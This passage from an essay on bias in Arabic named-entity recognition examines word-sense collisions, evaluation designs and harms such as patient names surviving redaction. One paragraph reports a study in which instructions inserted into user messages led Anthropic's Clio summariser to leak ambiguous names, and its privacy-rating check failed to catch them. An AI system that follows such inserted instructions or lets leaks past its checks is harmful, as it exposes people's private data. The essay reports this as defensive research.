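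The smaller number is still useful for estimating how much harm would remain if the tokenizer treated both kinds of name alike. Splitting an effect this way is called mediation analysis. *Decomposing mental health inequities* stresses that this method assumes a causal order, with the added variable lying on the path from cause to outcome. That order might not hold for a famous city, because people may write about it so often that its name would be a single token even without a second meaning.

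String frequency causes more trouble as a control. If the strings for Beirut and Djedida were equally common, a regression that controls for frequency would treat the two places as equally well known, even though most occurrences of Djedida are the adjective, not the village. The control therefore removes some of the effect of having a common second meaning but doesn't remove the effect of the village's obscurity. The estimated number of mentions of the place itself is a better control.

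### Changing one thing at a time

The regression still compares different names, which may differ in ways nobody thought to measure. Another approach is to keep the name and change something around it. (Switching the whole text to English changes too many things at once.)

In *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) tested models on the same names in different senses. They collected 5,275 English sentences from Wikipedia that used a name in an unusual sense, such as "Obama is located in far southwestern Fukui Prefecture", where Obama is a Japanese city. A control set of similar size used the same names in an easier sense, such as Obama the president. Versions of BERT trained on a standard news dataset scored more than 98 F1 on the control set but only about 75 on the unusual sentences. Neither a larger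 BERT nor one trained on four times as much labelled data did better.

Both sets came from Wikipedia and used the same names, so neither unfamiliar names nor an unfamiliar kind of text can explain the difference. But the score of 75 does not measure how often models fail in ordinary text, because Ghaddar and colleagues chose sentences that an older program had got wrong with high confidence.

A simple program also checked that the context was sufficient. It received each sentence with a blank in place of the name and guessed the type from the surrounding words. For the Fukui sentence, it assigned a 61% probability to a location and 11% to a person. Arabic extraction texts need a similar check, perhaps with human readers. If readers cannot tell that the blank is a place, a model's failure on that text is little evidence of how well it uses context.

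An evaluator could test *matrooha* the same way, using it for a place in some sentences and to mean "proposed" in others, and counting errors of both kinds. Both uses are needed because a model that called every *matrooha* a place would make no errors on a test that contained only places.

The following four tests are proposals, though some draw on published experiments.

An evaluator can test for ambiguity by adding vowel marks. Marks distinguish Jeddah from "grandmother", because the first short vowel differs, but not makloube the dish from the adjective. If marks help by removing ambiguity, they should help with Jeddah but not with makloube or Beirut.

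The evaluator should add vowel marks only to the name, because marking the whole text can lower accuracy. Inoue, Alhafni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diacritics Matter?*, added marks to nearly every word in three Arabic benchmarks, and the average accuracy of nine models fell from 62.8% to 56.2%, though GPT-4o lost less than a percentage point. The few marks already in the texts made almost no difference. Some of the loss may have come from wrong marks, since the program that added them gets about one word in nine wrong. In a separate collection of texts, full marking raised the number of tokens per word from 2.6 to 5.8 with Llama 3.1's tokenizer. Vowel marks also lowered accuracy in the Arabic-Hebrew study by Liang and colleagues.

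Even a marked name on its own will probably have more tokens than usual, so the test needs makloube and Beirut as controls. Suppose marks raise accuracy from 70% to 78% on names like Jeddah but lower it by 3 points on names like makloube and Beirut. The unfamiliar spelling then seems to lower accuracy by 3 points, and the information in the marks seems to raise it by about 11.

The Wikipedia dataset from Bondok and colleagues could supply correct marks for many names, since it pairs each fully marked proper noun with its English equivalent. GPT-4o is a less reliable source because they found that it had trouble with ambiguous names and spelling variants.

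An evaluator can test for ambiguity by adding a cue. In Arabic, a single word before the name is enough to say "the city of". This makes the "grandmother" reading of Jeddah unlikely, so it should help more with Jeddah than with Beirut. But Beirut also has less room to improve. If the cue raised accuracy from 70% to 88% on ambiguous names and from 90% to 95% on unambiguous ones, the gains would be 18 and 5 points, but errors would fall by 60% and 50%, a less striking difference.

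A cue also helps when a place is unfamiliar to the model, so the comparison should include villages that are just as obscure but have unambiguous names. If the cue helps both groups equally, the problem was probably unfamiliarity.

An evaluator can get similar information without adding anything, by checking how a model's answers for the same name vary between texts. Pham and colleagues did this with five texts per name. Gemini 2.5 Flash was inconsistent on at least 10% of the names in every ambiguous category, whereas all the models were consistent on about 95% or more of the common names. If a model recognises a name in some texts but not in others, it can read that name correctly when the context is clear enough.

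An evaluator can replace Djedida with the name of an invented village. The invented name has no second meaning, and no model was trained on text about the village. If a model recognises the invented name more often than Djedida in the same texts, a lack of knowledge about Djedida cannot be the reason, and the word's other meaning is the most likely cause.

An evaluator could also test for favouritism with invented names, half Arab-sounding and half Western-sounding, that don't differ in fame or meaning. The two kinds would still look different because foreign names have more long vowels, which may make them easier to recognise as names. If the Western-sounding names scored higher, the evaluator would need to check again with Arab-sounding names of the same length and number of vowels.

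*A Rigorous Study on Named Entity Recognition* (2020) reports a related experiment that replaced names in a way that removed the patterns typical of their type, but kept the replacements consistent between the training and test data. Performance fell by more than 40% for most entity types. The study also found that some sentences became ambiguous without the original name. For example, a reader can't tell from "… is great, we like it" that the missing name is a film title.

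Ghaddar and colleagues object to such replacements for that reason, and because artificial strings of words differ from models' training text. The first objection matters less if readers have already checked that the context is sufficient. The second still applies, but this difference would make invented names harder for a model, so the result would be more convincing if the model still found them easier than Djedida.

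An evaluator could put an Arab and a Western entity in the same passage, since the usual extraction texts are unlikely to reveal a preference for either. For example, the passage could say that a delegation left Beirut for Denver, and the question could ask which city it left. The evaluator would also swap the cities and ask about the destination, so that neither city was always first or always the right answer.

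If a model reads the ambiguous name Jeddah as "grandmother", Denver is the only city left in the passage, and the model will answer "Denver" even if it has no preference for the West. An evaluator should compare this result with the result for a passage in which the other city is Arab too.

| Correct answer | Other city in the passage | Expected if the model favours Western names | Expected if it misreads ambiguous names |
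|---|---|---|---|
| Beirut | Denver | Often answers "Denver" | Few errors |
| Denver | Beirut | Few errors | Few errors |
| Jeddah | Denver | Often answers "Denver" | Often answers "Denver" |
| Jeddah | Beirut | Answers "Beirut" less often than it answered "Denver" | Answers "Beirut" about as often as it answered "Denver" |

These tests all concern names already in the text. To study which names a model is more likely to put in a blank, an evaluator could use the four groups from the two-by-two design in text infilling and measure the probability of the whole name instead of an average over its tokens.

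### What wrong answers reveal

Two models can have the same accuracy but make different mistakes. Naous and Xu report how often models were right but do not break down the wrong answers. Pham and colleagues broke down the wrong answers for English names, and also read the reasoning that some models wrote before answering. They concluded that the models mostly confused the names with the things they resembled.

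In extraction tasks, an omission is the least informative mistake. If a model answers that the text contains no city, it may have read "Jeddah" as "grandmother" or failed to recognise an unfamiliar name. Asking the model what the word means in the sentence could help distinguish the two. The answer "grandmother" would be fairly direct evidence of a misreading, although a model's account of its own answer is not always reliable.

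If the model wrongly answers with another phrase from the text, such as "her kitchen" in the makloube example, this suggests that it was looking for a dish and had ruled out the right one. If it makes this mistake with makloube but not with an equally obscure dish whose name has only one meaning, the ambiguity of the name is a good explanation.

A Western name that appears nowhere in the text is the clearest sign of favouritism. If the text mentions makloube and the model answers "lasagna", a misreading alone does not explain why it chose an Italian dish. The evaluator should still count how often the model answers with a famous Arab dish, because a model that replaces rare dishes with famous ones of any origin has a bias toward familiar dishes.

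Some answers count as wrong only because of the scoring. Arabic attaches short words such as "in" and "and" to the next word, so a model may copy "in-Beirut" as a single string. It may also leave the article off Al-Hamraa. Strict matching would count both as errors, and missing articles would probably lower scores for Arab places more than for Western ones. Younes adds that researchers often do not document how their NER scoring software behaves, and that inconsistent labels can limit the score any model can reach. Reading a hundred wrong answers from each group, Arab and Western, would show how much of a gap comes from the scoring.

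Most results fit more than one explanation, so no single result can show which is correct. The table lists which explanations each result would support and whether anyone has published the test.

| Result | Explanation it supports | Status of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity lowers accuracy equally for Arab and Western names | Collision | Proposed; Naous and Xu tested only the Arab half |
| Unambiguous Arab names trail equally well-known Western ones | Favouritism, or an unmeasured difference between the names | Partly published by Naous and Xu, without matching for fame |
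| Ambiguity lowers accuracy only for Arab names | A Western advantage in unclear cases, from favouritism or better knowledge | Proposed |
| A model recognises a name in its usual sense but not in an unusual one | Too little use of context | Published for English by Ghaddar and colleagues |
| Vowel marks help with Jeddah but not with makloube or Beirut | Collision | Proposed |
| "The city of" helps ambiguous villages more than equally obscure unambiguous ones | Collision | Proposed |
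| "The city of" helps both kinds of village equally | Too little training text about the places | Proposed |
| A model recognises an invented village more often than Djedida | Collision | Proposed |
| "Denver" replaces Beirut more often than "Beirut" replaces Denver | Favouritism | Proposed |
| "Denver" and "Beirut" replace Jeddah equally often | Collision | Proposed |
| The gap shrinks when readers accept answers such as "in-Beirut" | Scoring rules | Proposed |

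## Whether a gap without favouritism is still a bias

If these tests show that collisions cause a model's entire accuracy gap, people could still disagree about whether the gap is a bias, because "bias" has two common meanings. It can mean that a model favours one group, or that it serves one group worse for whatever reason.

A hospital might use a language model to remove patients' names from Arabic records before sharing them with researchers. Suppose one patient is named Salima, which is also the feminine form of "healthy". Arabic has no word for "is" in the present tense, so the same two words can mean "the patient Salima" or "the patient is healthy". If the model treats "Salima" as the adjective, it leaves her name in the record.

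### The case for calling it "perceived" bias

Naous and Xu use the phrase "perceived bias" because the models they tested did badly on Arab places with ambiguous names, not on Arab places in general. By the same logic, the hospital's model doesn't favour Western patients over Arab ones. It should have little trouble with Maryam, an Arab name with no everyday second meaning, and might well miss a Western patient called Sam, whose name looks like the Arabic for "poisonous".

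A charge of favouritism can also lead developers to fix the wrong problem. They might train the model to prefer Arab names to Western ones, which would not teach it to tell a patient's name from an adjective. They could even close the gap by making the model worse at finding Western names, which would still leave Salima's name in the record.

This argument shows that the model has no preference for the West, but it doesn't show that the gap is harmless or fair. Naous and Xu don't claim that it is, since they present their findings as groundwork for "culturally fair" models.

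### What the errors cost

Salima loses the same privacy whether the model prefers Western names or misreads hers. In the Arabic extraction tests, Llama 3.3 missed 36.6% of Arab women's first names and 22.6% of Western ones. If a redaction tool did equally badly, it would leave 366 of every 1,000 Arab names in the records, compared with 226 of every 1,000 Western ones. (Redaction is a different task, and newer models may do much better.)

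Closing this gap would hide 140 of the 366 Arab names, but the other 226 would still be visible. Narrowing the gap is therefore a different goal from improving protection. For example, when Xiao and colleagues gave the redaction tool spaCy extra training, it protected patients much better but remained about as unequal as before.

Names that are also adjectives are especially hard to redact. Pham and colleagues point out that a tool may still remove a name that it has put in the wrong category. If it labels Charlotte as a city and also removes places, it will still remove the name. But there is no reason for a tool to remove an adjective such as "healthy", so a name mistaken for one is likely to stay in the text.

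A second check may fail on the same names. Pham and colleagues tested this with Clio, Anthropic's summarising system, by adding to the users' messages a request to keep a certain term intact. Summaries then leaked names resembling something else more than four times as often as before (18.2%), but leaked common names no more often. Clio also uses a model to rate privacy from 1 (identifiable) to 5 (not identifiable), and discards anything below 3. Summaries that leaked a common name scored 1.4 on average, while those that leaked a mineral-like name scored 3.4, above the cutoff. These names were one letter away from another word and appeared in English texts, so the figures may not apply to Arabic adjectives.

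Patients are unlikely to find out about such errors. Pham and colleagues warn that those affected may not know where the harm came from and may have little recourse. They also mention credit agencies that marked people's files as criminal because their names resembled those of people under government sanctions, a kind of error that can happen even when nobody dislikes the name.

### Who is harmed, and how

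An accuracy gap doesn't measure how much harm a system does. A model that misses makloube when sorting recipes could have as large a gap as the one in the hospital, but it would harm hardly anyone.

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett et al., 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many did not explain why the behaviour they studied was harmful. About a third had no apparent ethical motivation, and these often dealt only with performance. The paper asks researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

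In the hospital example, the tool exposes the medical information of patients with ambiguous names, most of whom are Arab. This is unfair because the staff chose the tool and the patients had no say, and because the spelling of a name is no reason to protect someone's records less. If the model favoured Western names, patients with unambiguous Arab names, such as Maryam, would be at risk too. The cause of the gap therefore affects who is harmed, even where the harm to each person is the same.

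Blodgett and colleagues distinguish *allocational harms*, in which a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, from *representational harms*, in which it demeans a group, portrays it less favourably or fails to recognise that it exists. They count differences in performance as representational harms. That classification doesn't quite fit the hospital example, where the main problem is that strangers can read Salima's medical history.

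They also ask what extra burdens fall on communities that a system serves badly. In their example, software for detecting offensive posts tends to rate African-American English as more offensive than other English, so its speakers may have to change how they write to keep their posts online. Similarly, doctors writing in Arabic might have to put a title before every patient's name, or staff might have to check each record by hand.

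### What developers chose

Developers chose the tokenizer, the training data and the tests, even though they did not invent Arabic spelling. Blodgett and colleagues found that nearly all the papers they surveyed looked for bias in a system's predictions, and many also looked in its datasets, but most ignored the ethical side of other development decisions.

The three choices are not equally important to this argument. It is still unclear how much the tokenizer contributes to the errors. Developers can change the mix of training data, but they can't easily make up for the small amount of Arabic on the web. They have the most control over testing. A developer who reports one average for all names, or tests only in English, will not notice that the model misses Salima. Once developers know about the problem, they can less easily blame it on Arabic spelling.

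Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised only 59% of the names that Pham and colleagues collected, while the newer Gemini 3.0 models recognised over 90% of the same names in the same texts. The earlier failures were therefore not an unavoidable result of how people spell their names. Some sentences are unclear even to people, however, as the survey by Pham and colleagues found. For example, a perfect reader might have to guess the meaning of a record that contains only the words for "the patient Salima".

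### Technical and pre-existing bias

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum use "bias" for systems that systematically and unfairly discriminate against some people in favour of others. Their definition doesn't require intent or a preference. It excludes a single random error, which isn't systematic, and a lender's refusal of people who repeatedly fail to pay their debts, which isn't unfair. A tool that regularly exposes people because their names are also adjectives meets both conditions.

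Friedman and Nissenbaum divide bias by its source:

- *Pre-existing bias* comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes that were there before the system.
- *Technical bias* comes from technical limits or design decisions.
- *Emergent bias* appears once people use the system, for example because they differ from the users its designers had in mind.

One of their examples of technical bias is a flawed random-number generator that favours people near the end of a database. Its programmer need not have anything against the people at the beginning. The misreading of Salima is similar because it results from how the model processes an ambiguous string.

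The other two kinds may also play a part. If the model uses context poorly because it learned from too little Arabic text, an existing inequality between languages has contributed to the error. If the developers designed the tool for English, where capital letters help identify names, and the hospital used it on Arabic, the bias is partly emergent.

By Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, a gap caused entirely by word-sense collisions can be a real bias. "Technical bias" therefore describes it better than "perceived bias", which fits the apparent favouritism but is misleading for the gap as a whole.

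### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US employment law makes a similar distinction. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a characteristic such as race or religion, usually on purpose. *Disparate impact* occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than others without sufficient justification.

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) applies these ideas to software that learns from data. It argues that when such software discriminates, its programmers rarely intended it, so disparate impact is usually the more promising basis for a complaint. The redaction tool also looks more like a case of disparate impact, since it contains no rule about Arab patients. The reasoning in employment law is useful for examining a dispute over medical records, although that law would not decide it.

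Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US agency that enforces this law that a disparate-impact case has three steps. For the hospital, they would look like this:

1. The patients show that the tool misses Arab names more often than Western ones.
2. The hospital argues that it needs the tool, perhaps because checking every record by hand would take too long. This defence could succeed even though the tool makes mistakes. In employment cases, as Barocas and Selbst explain, a test that predicts job performance need not be perfect, and courts disagree about how strict to be.
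3. The patients point to an alternative that would do the job with less harm to them, such as a newer model or an extra check for ambiguous names.

The third step depends on knowing the cause of the gap. A tool trained on more Arabic text would not be a better alternative if it still read Salima's name as the adjective meaning "healthy".

Barocas and Selbst also ask whether the higher cost of collecting data about marginalised groups justifies assessing them less accurately. In an Arab country, a developer would have trouble using cost as a defence, because the tool serves most of the hospital's patients badly.

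These rules rest on two views of what makes discrimination wrong, and Barocas and Selbst argue that learning software brings them into conflict. On the *anticlassification* view, discrimination is wrong because it sorts people by race, sex or a similar trait, and on the *antisubordination* view, it is wrong because it keeps a disadvantaged group at a disadvantage. The case for "perceived" bias is closer to the first view, since the model doesn't sort patients by origin. The reply is closer to the second, because speakers of a language that technology already serves poorly get less protection.

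Blame is a separate matter. A review of Barocas and Selbst in Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that if "the computer did it", it is hard to explain in legal terms who has done wrong. But the hospital can owe its patients a better tool even if nobody acted badly.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

If the model misses a name because the name is rare, more text containing it should help. The evidence for Arabic is indirect. Naous and Xu found that accuracy rose with frequency among the rarer entities, but they did not test whether adding text improved a model. Xiao and colleagues tested this more directly, though they used English clinical notes.

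More training text may do little to help a model recognise an ambiguous name. Suppose the Arabic string for Salima, which can also mean "healthy", occurs 10,000 times in the training data, 100 of them as a name. Doubling the amount of similar text would give 200 uses as a name and 19,800 as an adjective. The extra examples might help somewhat, but names would still make up only 1% of the uses. More medical text could even make matters worse, because doctors often write that an organ is healthy. Adding 1,000 sentences about women called Salima would raise the share to 10%, but the model might then start removing the word "healthy" from records. Nobody seems to have tested these effects on Arabic names.

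The remedy for a word-sense collision is better use of context. Ghaddar and colleagues trained for this in English by adding noise to the model's representations of some names, which forced it to rely more on the surrounding words. Accuracy on names in unusual senses improved. Pham and colleagues found that prompt hints also helped, but they wrote the hints with the benchmark in mind and describe them as somewhat impractical. Naous and Xu call for better tokenizers but did not build or test one.

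Correcting learned associations, such as the link between Arab names and poverty in stories, requires changes to the training data or to later training. Naous and Xu leave the causes of these associations to future work. Barocas and Selbst warn that when data reflects past discrimination, there is often no obvious way to correct it. Cohere's experiment with cultural markers is encouraging, but it did not measure preferences between Arab and Western entities.

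| Cause of the gap | Proposed remedy | What researchers have tested | What remains an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little text about an entity | More text about that entity | More varied names in English clinical notes | That more text would help with rare Arab entities |
| Collision | Better use of context | Training with noise and prompt hints, both in English | That the gains would carry over to Arabic names that are also words |
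| Collision, possibly worsened by the tokenizer | A different tokenizer | Effects on general accuracy, not on ambiguous Arabic names | That a new tokenizer would help with these names |
| Learned association | Changes to data or training | Cultural markers, on benchmarks of social norms and social bias | That the changes would reduce a preference for Western entities |

Even without a better model, the hospital could have a simple program search each record for its patients' names, which it already knows. This would catch Salima whatever caused the model's error, but would miss relatives and other people who aren't on the hospital's patient list. The program would also remove "healthy" from the records of any patient called Salima, which could make them less useful for research.

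Someone therefore has to decide how many adjectives can be wrongly deleted to protect one name. In *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) argues that turning a problem into formal rules can reveal the values behind it. A developer who counts both kinds of error equally has already decided that deleting "healthy" is as bad as revealing a patient's name.
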